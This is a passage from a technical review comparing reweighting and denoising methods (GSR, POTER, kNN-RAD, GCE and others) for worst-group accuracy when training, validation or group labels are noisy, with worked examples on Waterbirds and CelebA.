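GSR sets aside a random tenth of the training data, trains a network on the rest by ERM, and freezes the features. It then gives each held-out example a weight w_i and refits the last layer on the weighted examples. Next it estimates how a small increase in w_i would change the loss on the trusted set, which the paper calls the target set. The estimate is the *influence* of the example,

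I_i = −∇L_targetᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i,

where ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the example's own loss, ∇L_target is the gradient of the loss on the target set, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. A negative value means that more weight would reduce the target loss. GSR calculates the influence separately for each group, combines the results with greater emphasis on groups with high loss, changes the weights accordingly and refits. It repeats this up to 100 times. Because only a regularised linear layer is changing, the training problem is convex and the formula is exact. Leaving out H⁻¹ lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 92.9% to 87.5%.

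Two examples with the same loss can have different outcomes if their features differ. With two classes, the gradient for the last layer is (p − y)φ(x), where p is the probability of "waterbird", y is 1 if the label is "waterbird" and 0 otherwise, and φ(x) is the feature vector. For both the mallard and the sparrow, p − y is −0.98, so their gradients can differ only through the features. More weight on the sparrow may help at first, since it trains the model to predict "waterbird" on land backgrounds, which is right for the target set's waterbirds on land. But it also raises the loss on the target set's landbirds on land. More weight on the mallard can help in the same way without raising that loss, provided that the features distinguish the birds.

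Qiao and colleagues tested GSR under noise by flipping up to 40% of the labels in the held-out tenth of the training data. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, and almost all the mislabelled minority examples on Waterbirds received weights near zero. But the Waterbirds result is based on few examples. The held-out set has 479 images, so it should contain about 24 minority images, of which about 10 would be mislabelled at 40% noise.

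The noise was also confined to the held-out tenth of the training data. The network had learned its features from the other nine tenths, with their original labels, and the labels were clean in both the target set and the validation set used to select the model. On Waterbirds, the target set has 600 images, more than the noisy set it helps to clean. A simpler method, DFR, refits the last layer on group-balanced trusted images. It also scored 92.9% on Waterbirds with clean labels, and noise in the held-out images could not have affected it. GSR has a clearer advantage on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, where it scored 78.5% and DFR 74.7%, but the main noise results are for Waterbirds.

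In another experiment, Qiao and colleagues removed every minority image from the data that trained the features, then applied GSR as before. GSR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 5 points, to 87.8%, while plain ERM's fell from 74.9% to 32.6%. So even if a denoising method discards the minority examples, a pretrained network can still have usable features, provided someone has trusted examples with which to refit the last layer. GSR lowers average accuracy, however, from 98.1% with ERM to 94.9% on clean Waterbirds, and from 92.1% to 85.9% on CivilComments.

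### Distance to a reference set

POTER, the method of Jo and colleagues, uses *optimal transport* to compare training examples with a reference set of validation images. Optimal transport finds the way to move one distribution onto another with the least total movement. The comparison uses features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so wrong labels in the new dataset can't have affected them.

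Imagine that the training images labelled "waterbird" share one unit of mass equally, and that the reference waterbirds do the same. A transport plan states how much mass moves from each training image to each reference image. Moving mass between images x_i and x′_j costs

C_ij = ‖φ(x_i) − φ(x′_j)‖² if their labels match, and infinity if they don't.

The infinite cost lets the algorithm solve a separate problem for each class. Without it, the algorithm might match a landbird on water to a reference waterbird on water because they share a background.

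The solution gives each training image a *potential* f_i, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image had slightly more mass. An image in a region where the training data are scarce relative to the reference has a low potential, and an image far from every reference image has a high one. POTER turns potentials into weights by minimising Σ f_i w_i plus τ times a penalty for departing from equal weights. The solution is

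w_i = exp(−f_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(−f_j/τ).

Two potentials that differ by τ give weights that differ by a factor of 2.7, and a difference of 3τ gives a factor of 20. POTER then gives the classes equal total weight, caps the largest weights, and trains one network by ERM on examples drawn according to the weights.

In a simplified case, the squared distance between two photographs is c if only the backgrounds differ, b if only the kinds of bird differ, and b + c if both do. Half of the reference waterbirds are on land and half on water. At 10% noise, about 70% of the training images labelled "waterbird" are waterbirds on water, 26% are mislabelled landbirds on land, and only 4% are waterbirds on land, so much of the mass has to move to the reference waterbirds on land. If the mallard, a waterbird on land, has a potential of 0, then an ordinary waterbird on water has a potential of c and the sparrow,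 a mislabelled landbird on land, has a potential of b. With b = 2, c = 1 and τ = 0.5, the ordinary waterbird gets 0.14 times the mallard's weight and the sparrow gets 0.02 times.

The same calculation gives a less favourable result at 30% noise. Mislabelled landbirds on land are then numerous enough to fill the land side of the reference, and waterbirds on water get a lower potential than the mallard. The sparrow still has the highest potential of the three. Real features are less tidy, but this suggests that heavy noise can weaken the preference for minority examples before it removes the preference for correct labels.

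With clean labels, POTER gave waterbirds on land an average weight of 10.2 and landbirds on water an average of 6.3, compared with 1 under ordinary training. Based on the group counts, this raised these two minority groups' share of the total weight from 5% to about 36%.

When Jo and colleagues replaced the optimal transport potentials with the distance from each image to its nearest reference images in the same class, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.9% to 76.7%. Any number of training images can be close to the same few reference images, and a distance-based method would give them all high weights. Optimal transport divides a fixed amount of reference mass among them, so images in crowded regions get lower weights.

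POTER can work with little reference data. With clean training labels on Waterbirds, it scored 89.8% with 60 reference images and 90.9% with the full 599. When Jo and colleagues used no group labels, taking the whole validation set as the reference and choosing settings by average accuracy, it scored 89.3%. But they note that this validation set covers the groups fairly evenly. Blond men make up only 0.9% of the images in CelebA's validation set, so using that whole set as the reference would probably fail. POTER also can't build a complete reference if a group is missing from the validation data, and its theory covers only how the weights are constructed, not how accurate the resulting network is.

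### Unequal comparisons

Jo and colleagues report the following worst-group accuracies, with noise in all the training stages of kNN-RAD:

| Dataset | Method | Clean | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| Waterbirds | kNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| Waterbirds | POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |
| CelebA | END | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |
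| CelebA | kNN-RAD | 83.9% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 70.2% |
| CelebA | POTER | 90.4% | 87.6% | 82.8% | 78.2% |

POTER has the highest score in every noisy column, but the methods did not start with the same information:

| Method | Use of group-labelled images | Noise in the tests | Features behind the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| END | choosing the model | whole training set | trained on noisy labels |
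| DENEB | none | training and validation data | trained on noisy labels |
| kNN-RAD (Stromberg and colleagues) | choosing settings | last-layer data only | trained on clean labels |
| kNN-RAD (Jo and colleagues) | choosing settings | all training stages | trained on noisy labels |
| GSR | computing weights, choosing the model | a tenth of the training set | trained on clean labels |
| POTER | reference set, choosing the model | whole training set | pretrained on ImageNet |

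The comparison between END and label spreading is the least fair. Stromberg and colleagues copied END's scores from Oh and colleagues, who trained their networks on noisy labels and data with a 95% correlation. Their own method, kNN-RAD, used clean features and, on Waterbirds, balanced backgrounds. Its 5-point lead over END at 30% noise on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that neighbours are a better signal than entropy. In Jo and colleagues' rerun, END is 13 points ahead.

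At a high noise rate of 30%, POTER leads END by only 3.5 points on Waterbirds and 0.4 on CelebA, where END's scores vary by 3 points between runs. Jo and colleagues copied END's scores because its code is not public, so the two methods' training settings differ. POTER's final network used a very small learning rate and, on Waterbirds, an exceptionally strong weight decay of 1.0, both of which make memorisation harder. The noise comparison doesn't include an ordinary network trained with the same settings, so it doesn't show how much of POTER's noise tolerance comes from those settings and how much from the weights.

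The gap between POTER and kNN-RAD, 16 points on Waterbirds and 8 on CelebA at 30% noise, may also come from their features. POTER computes its weights from features that the label noise did not affect, while kNN-RAD votes using features that it did. Jo and colleagues tested POTER with features from a network trained on Waterbirds and got 91.0%, but only with clean labels. Repeating that test with noisy labels would show whether transport itself is more robust than voting.

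On CivilComments, where AFR did well because it balances the classes, POTER had no advantage at high noise. At 30% noise, POTER scored 63.1%, AFR 63.3% and kNN-RAD 62.9%. Stromberg and colleagues report 78.6% for kNN-RAD on the same dataset at that noise rate, but they use four groups, based on whether a comment mentions any identity, while Jo and colleagues use 16.

DENEB is the only one of these methods that uses no group labels at any stage, and its validation labels are as noisy as its training labels. Its scores on Colored MNIST are more impressive given these constraints, but nobody has compared it with the other methods on Waterbirds or CelebA under the same conditions.

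POTER's user also has to decide what the reference should contain. For symmetric noise, Jo and colleagues used equal numbers of majority and minority examples from each class. For clean labels and for noise confined to minority groups, they used only minority examples. They don't explain the change, but if the background affects the features more than the bird does, the sparrow would be closer to a reference made only of waterbirds on land than a waterbird on water would be. So the right choice depends on the kind of noise, which Jo and colleagues knew because they had added it.

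## Noise concentrated in one group, and noisy validation data

Symmetric noise is the least harmful kind for a minority group. It weakens the evidence from every group in the same proportion, so a model that recognises birds still fits the labels better than one that uses the background. Noise in the minority groups alone can make the background model fit better, while barely changing the overall noise rate.

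### Forty per cent of a small group

Suppose someone flips 40% of the labels in the two minority groups of Waterbirds and leaves the majority groups alone. About 96 of the 4,795 training labels (2%) are then wrong. Of the 56 waterbirds on land, about 34 keep their correct label and 22 are mislabeled as landbirds.

The damage is much greater than 2% suggests. In a two-class task, a model disagrees with the given label if it is right and the label is wrong, or if it is wrong and the label is right. If its true error rate in group g is R_g, its measured error rate there is therefore η_g + (1 − 2η_g)R_g. With π_g as the group's share of the data, the measured error rate over the whole set is

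Σ_g π_g η_g + Σ_g π_g (1 − 2η_g) R_g.

The first sum is the same for every model. In the second sum, noise multiplies each group's share by 1 − 2η_g. Symmetric noise shrinks all the shares by the same factor, so the ranking of models doesn't change. With 40% noise in the minority groups alone, their share falls from 5% to 1%, while the majority's stays at 95%.

To see the effect, compare a model that uses only the background with one that recognises birds but makes the same small share of errors in every group:

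| Noise | Wrong labels overall | Measured error, background model | True error below which the bird model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Symmetric, 10% | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| Minority groups only, 40% | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| Minority groups only, 60% | 3% | 2% | the bird model never wins |

The noise-tolerance theorem of Ghosh and colleagues assumes that every example has the same noise rate, which is false in the last two rows. Their result for varying rates requires a model with no errors on clean labels. At 40% noise, a model that uses the bird and has an error rate of only 2% fits the given labels worse than one that uses the background. Above 50%, most of the given labels in the minority groups are wrong, so the model that best fits them misclassifies every minority example, and more data of the same kind would not help.

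Qiao and Low's count of memorised exceptions leads to a similar conclusion. A model that uses the bird has to memorise 96 wrong labels, while one that uses the background has to memorise 144 correctly labelled minority images. The difference is only 48, the same as under 40% *symmetric* noise, which would corrupt twenty times as many labels.

Noise-robust losses suit this case badly because the wrong labels agree with the background. If a model gives the label suggested by the background a probability of 0.95, GCE with q = 0.7 keeps 96% of the cross-entropy gradient from a mislabelled minority example but only 12% from a correctly labelled one. Upweighting high-loss examples should work better here than it does under symmetric noise. A first network that used only the background would misclassify only the 144 correctly labelled minority images, so JTT would duplicate no mislabelled images.

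### Label spreading and POTER under concentrated noise

Jo and colleagues tested neither prediction, but they did compare label spreading (kNN-RAD) with their own method, POTER, on this kind of noise. On Waterbirds they corrupted both minority groups, and on CelebA only blond men. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Noise rate in the affected groups | Waterbirds, kNN-RAD | Waterbirds, POTER | CelebA, kNN-RAD | CelebA, POTER |
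|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.1% | 90.0% | 79.4% | 90.6% |
| 20% | 77.5% | 89.0% | 76.9% | 88.0% |
| 30% | 72.6% | 86.4% | 73.3% | 87.6% |
| 40% | 52.9% | 84.8% | 70.4% | 87.2% |
| 50% | 17.9% | 82.4% | 73.0% | 87.2% |
| 60% | 7.5% | 78.3% | 63.7% | 84.8% |

With concentrated noise at a rate of 30%, kNN-RAD scored 72.6% on Waterbirds, not far above its 68.9% under 30% symmetric noise, although only 1.5% of all labels were wrong instead of 30%. On CelebA it scored 73.3% with concentrated noise, which made about 0.3% of labels wrong, and 70.2% with symmetric noise.

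A vote among neighbours can fail at noise rates well below 50%, because some neighbours come from other groups. Suppose a fifth of a mallard's neighbours are landbirds on land and the rest are waterbirds, 40% of them mislabelled. Then 52% of the neighbours carry the label "landbird", and the vote relabels the mallard as a landbird.

The decline on CelebA is smaller, probably because blond women keep their correct labels and the network can still learn from them. On Waterbirds, the noise affects both groups in which the background is misleading.

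POTER's results depend on its clean, group-labelled validation set. When the reference contains only minority groups, POTER compares a waterbird on land mislabelled "landbird" with landbirds on water. The mislabelled image differs from these in both bird and background, so it should get a low weight. But the Waterbirds reference contains 133 correctly labelled waterbirds on land, whereas the training set has only about 22 at 60% noise. Methods that refit the last layer on such images might also do well, but the comparison does not include one.

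### GCE when one group has noisy labels

Zhang and colleagues trained with cross-entropy and GCE on four tabular datasets after corrupting the labels of one demographic group. Two of the datasets concern income, one concerns law students passing the bar exam (LSAC), and one concerns local crime rates. *Uniform* noise spread the errors over all wrong classes. *Asymmetric* noise changed one class into the other in two-class tasks, and each class into the next in the others. The scores are AUC on clean test labels, averaged over classes where there are more than two:

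| Dataset | Classes | Noise rate | CE, uniform | GCE, uniform | CE, asymmetric | GCE, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3 | 75% | 0.762 | 0.768 | 0.731 | 0.730 |
| Adult | 2 | 75% | 0.634 | 0.540 | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| LSAC | 2 | 40% | 0.587 | 0.459 | 0.581 | 0.462 |
| Crime | 5 | 75% | 0.613 | 0.604 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

GCE had a lower AUC in seven of the eight comparisons, but only the LSAC differences clearly exceed the variation between runs. This is modest evidence against GCE under group-concentrated noise. It has little bearing on minorities, because the experiment made the two groups equal in size and AUC was computed over both together. The experiment measured fairness as the difference in calibration between groups, and GCE did slightly better on this measure in five of the eight cases.

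Small groups can also benefit less from noise-robust training when the noise is spread evenly across groups. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (Adebayo, Hall and colleagues, 2023) tested three noise-aware training methods, including a robust loss, on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with a 30% minority. The minority's calibration was sensitive to noise even at low rates, while the majority's held up until about a quarter of the labels were wrong.

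### Fairness constraints on unequally noisy labels

Fairness researchers have studied group-dependent noise for longer, usually without a spurious feature. Many of their methods constrain training, for example by requiring equal *true positive rates* (the share of actual positives that the model recognises) across groups. They must compute the constraint from the given labels, so it can do harm if one group's labels are noisier than another's.

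Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, prove an extreme case. They consider two groups with identical data and as many positives as negatives. Group A has clean labels, and group B has symmetric noise at rate e. A classifier with true positive rate T and false positive rate F has a measured true positive rate of T in group A. In group B, a fraction e of the people labelled positive are really negative, so the measured rate is (1 − e)T + eF. If e is above zero, the two measured rates are equal only when T = F. A classifier that satisfies the constraint of equal measured rates must therefore accept real positives and real negatives equally often, which makes it useless to both groups.

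Results were similar on real data. Wang and colleagues flipped 30% of women's labels in the Adult dataset and required equal true positive rates for women and men. Accuracy fell from 91.6% to 88.3% for women and from 80.4% to 73.0% for men, even though the men's labels were clean. The false positive rate for men rose from 46.8% to 84.3%.

A model can also look fair when it is not. Suppose its measured true and false positive rates are 80% and 20% in both groups, while group B has 20% symmetric noise and balanced classes. The model must then be perfect for group B, with true rates of 100% and 0%, but not for group A. Wang and colleagues also conclude that equal measured rates conceal unequal true ones, but their formula for the size of the gap seems unreliable because it would give the perfect model a true positive rate of 68% in group B. The proof assumes that predictions depend on the true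 label only through the given label, which is wrong for a model that predicts from features that don't affect the noise.

The remedies require the noise rate of each group. One replaces the loss ℓ with a corrected loss whose average over noisy labels equals the clean loss. For two classes and symmetric noise at rate η_g, it is

[(1 − η_g) ℓ(given label) − η_g ℓ(other label)] / (1 − 2η_g).

At 40% noise, this is three times the loss on the given label minus twice the loss on the other. It is right on average, but the large coefficients amplify chance variation in the number of wrong labels. With 56 waterbirds on land, that number could easily be 18 or 27 instead of 22. An error in the assumed noise rate also changes the group's weight. If the true rate is 40%, assuming 30% gives the group half the weight it should have, and assuming 45% gives it twice the weight it should have. If the rate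 is above 50%, the user has to know that most of the labels are wrong, which they can't learn from the noisy labels alone.

Wang and colleagues' other remedy adapts peer loss by weighting each group by 1/(1 − 2η_g) under symmetric noise. It requires less information about each class's error rate, but it still requires the group of every example. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) proves that loss correction and peer loss each have, with non-negligible probability, higher error on rare examples than a model that memorises the noisy labels.

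Estimating the noise rates from the noisy data can remove the benefit of correcting for them. Zhang and colleagues tested *forward correction*, which applies the noise rates to a model's predictions before comparing them with the given labels. On Adult, with 60% uniform noise in one group, forward correction had an AUC of 0.799 with the true rates and 0.686 with estimated ones, compared with 0.760 for ordinary cross-entropy.

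Uncorrected noise can also affect people outside the noisy group. In *Multigroup Robustness* (2024), changing the labels of one demographic group made logistic regression's predictions more biased for other groups, because all groups share the same weights.

### How much real errors vary by group

Papers on this subject usually motivate it with examples from medicine and hiring. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which doctors missed heart disease more often in women than in men, and Wang and colleagues cite racial bias in crowdsourced labels of criminal activity. These examples are good reasons to expect unequal error rates, but they are not measurements of those rates in a machine-learning benchmark.

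Zhang and colleagues also used four datasets with natural label errors. In three of them, training on the noisy labels produced almost no difference in calibration between groups. One of these three was very unlikely to show an effect, because its groups are colour and greyscale images, and the experimenters removed the colour at random after people had labelled the images. The fourth dataset, which contains 856 students' exam results, had a calibration gap of 0.050, but a model trained on the clean labels had the same gap, so the label errors may not be the cause.

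Waterbirds itself may contain a natural example. If its mislabelled landbird species appear mostly against water, the errors are concentrated in a minority group.

### Choosing a model by a validation score

Practitioners choose q, the stopping point and the method using a validation score, usually average or worst-group accuracy, and both can be misleading.

Average validation accuracy may barely change even when minority-group accuracy improves a lot. CelebA's validation set has 19,867 images, of which 182 show blond men. Raising their accuracy from 50% to 80% adds only 0.27 points to the average, so a value of q that did this but lowered everyone else's accuracy by 0.3 points would be rejected. The minority group is a larger share of Waterbirds, where 133 of the 1,199 validation images show waterbirds on land. The same improvement for them adds 3.3 points, which helps explain why POTER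 lost only 1.6 points when Jo and colleagues chose its settings by average accuracy.

Worst-group accuracy reflects performance on the minority group but is computed from few images. If a model's true accuracy in a group is a, its accuracy on n random images from that group has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n). For a = 80% and n = 133, this is 3.5 points, and a 95% interval extends about 7 points either way. Comparing two models on the same images is somewhat more precise. If they are about equally accurate and exactly one of them is right on 10% of the images, the difference has a standard error of about 2.7 points. Many of the small differences between methods are still impossible to detect on the validation set.

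Taking the minimum of the measured group accuracies biases the estimate of worst-group accuracy downward. If both groups of waterbirds, with 133 images each, have a true accuracy of 80%, the lower of the two measured scores averages about 78%. Choosing the best of many epochs biases the estimate upward, because the chosen epoch scored highest on these images partly by chance.

Wrong validation labels make the estimate much less precise. The next table assumes that someone knows the noise rate and each image's true group, and corrects the measured accuracy m with the formula (m − η)/(1 − 2η). The model's true accuracy is again 80% and the group has 133 images:

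| Noise rate | Expected measured accuracy | Standard error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 3.5 points |
| 10% | 74% | 4.8 points |
| 20% | 68% | 6.7 points |
| 30% | 62% | 10.5 points |
| 40% | 56% | 21.5 points |

In practice the groups would come from the given labels, which is worse. At 30% symmetric noise, the Waterbirds validation images labelled "waterbird" with a land background would include about 93 waterbirds and 140 landbirds. A model that classified every bird correctly would score 40% in this group, while one that guessed at random would score about 50% in every group. Choosing a model by worst-group accuracy on these labels would therefore favour the random one.

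In experiments, errors in evaluation data affect small groups more. When Adebayo and colleagues randomly flipped test labels while keeping the model fixed, the measured calibration error changed by a larger percentage in the smallest group than in the largest on every dataset.

Zhang and colleagues' results show how noisy validation labels affect the choice of q. They drew q at random between 0 and 1, along with other settings, and chose among 20 trials by the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and labels. With uniform noise on Income, GCE's AUC was 0.768 when they used clean labels to choose and 0.646 when they used noisy ones. But on Adult, choosing with noisy labels gave the better AUC, 0.629 instead of 0.540, and in the other six cases the AUCs differed by at most 0.055. Clean validation labels helped a lot in one case but did not guarantee a good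 choice, partly because the Brier score and AUC measure different things.

### Wrong group annotations

Group labels can be wrong even if every class label is right, for example if an annotator records the wrong background. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, analyse two ways of balancing groups, removing majority examples and giving minority examples more weight. Suppose the minority groups make up 5% of the data and annotators record the wrong background with probability p. Their formulas then give:

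| Annotation error p | Annotated minority examples that really are minority | Minority share after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 5% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 32% | 16% |
| 20% | 17% | 9% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |

An error rate of only 5% in the group annotations halves the minority's share after balancing, because 5% of the large majority is nearly as many examples as the whole minority. At 50%, balancing has no effect. Stromberg and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier with squared loss, unlimited data and groups of a simple symmetric shape, worst-group accuracy declines smoothly to the level of ordinary training as the error rate rises, but not below it. In this setting, wrong annotations can remove the benefit of balancing but do no further harm. Wrong class labels can do much more harm, as JTT's near-zero scores showed.

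They also report that RAD, which trains without group annotations, beats methods that use them on several datasets once 5% of the annotations are wrong. RAD relies on the class labels instead, so it is a good choice only when the class labels are more reliable than the group annotations.

Wrong annotations also distort validation. If 5% of the gender labels in CelebA's validation set were wrong, the images annotated as blond men would include about 173 men and 144 women. A model with 50% accuracy on blond men and 95% on blond women would appear to score 70% on blond men.

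### How good the trusted data must be

Qiao and colleagues conclude from their experiments with group-robust sample reweighting that a limited annotation budget should go mainly to the quality of the trusted set. The sampling calculations support this, since a few hundred correct labels can determine which model someone chooses. But their trusted data were always clean, so the experiments did not measure the effect of errors in that set.

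Jo and colleagues did measure it for POTER on Waterbirds, by flipping class labels in the reference set:

| Noise rate in the reference | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 87.9% |
| 20% | 85.7% |
| 30% | 82.5% |

At a 30% noise rate, about 60% of the reference images labelled "waterbird" showed landbirds, because the reference had many more landbirds than waterbirds. An accuracy of 82.5% is surprisingly good with so many wrong labels. However, the mislabelled reference images show landbirds on water, and few training images labelled "waterbird" would have closely matched them, because those training images were not deliberately mislabelled.

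The size of the reference mattered less. Using a quarter of the images gave 91.1%. POTER lost only about a point with the smallest reference, which had 60 images and would have included only about 13 waterbirds on land. That reference was enough to compute useful weights, but accuracy measured on 13 images would have a standard error of 11 points, so choosing the settings still required the larger validation set. These tests changed the reference but not the training labels. If both were noisy, mislabelled training landbirds could match mislabelled reference landbirds and gain weight, and nobody has yet measured how much that would reduce accuracy.
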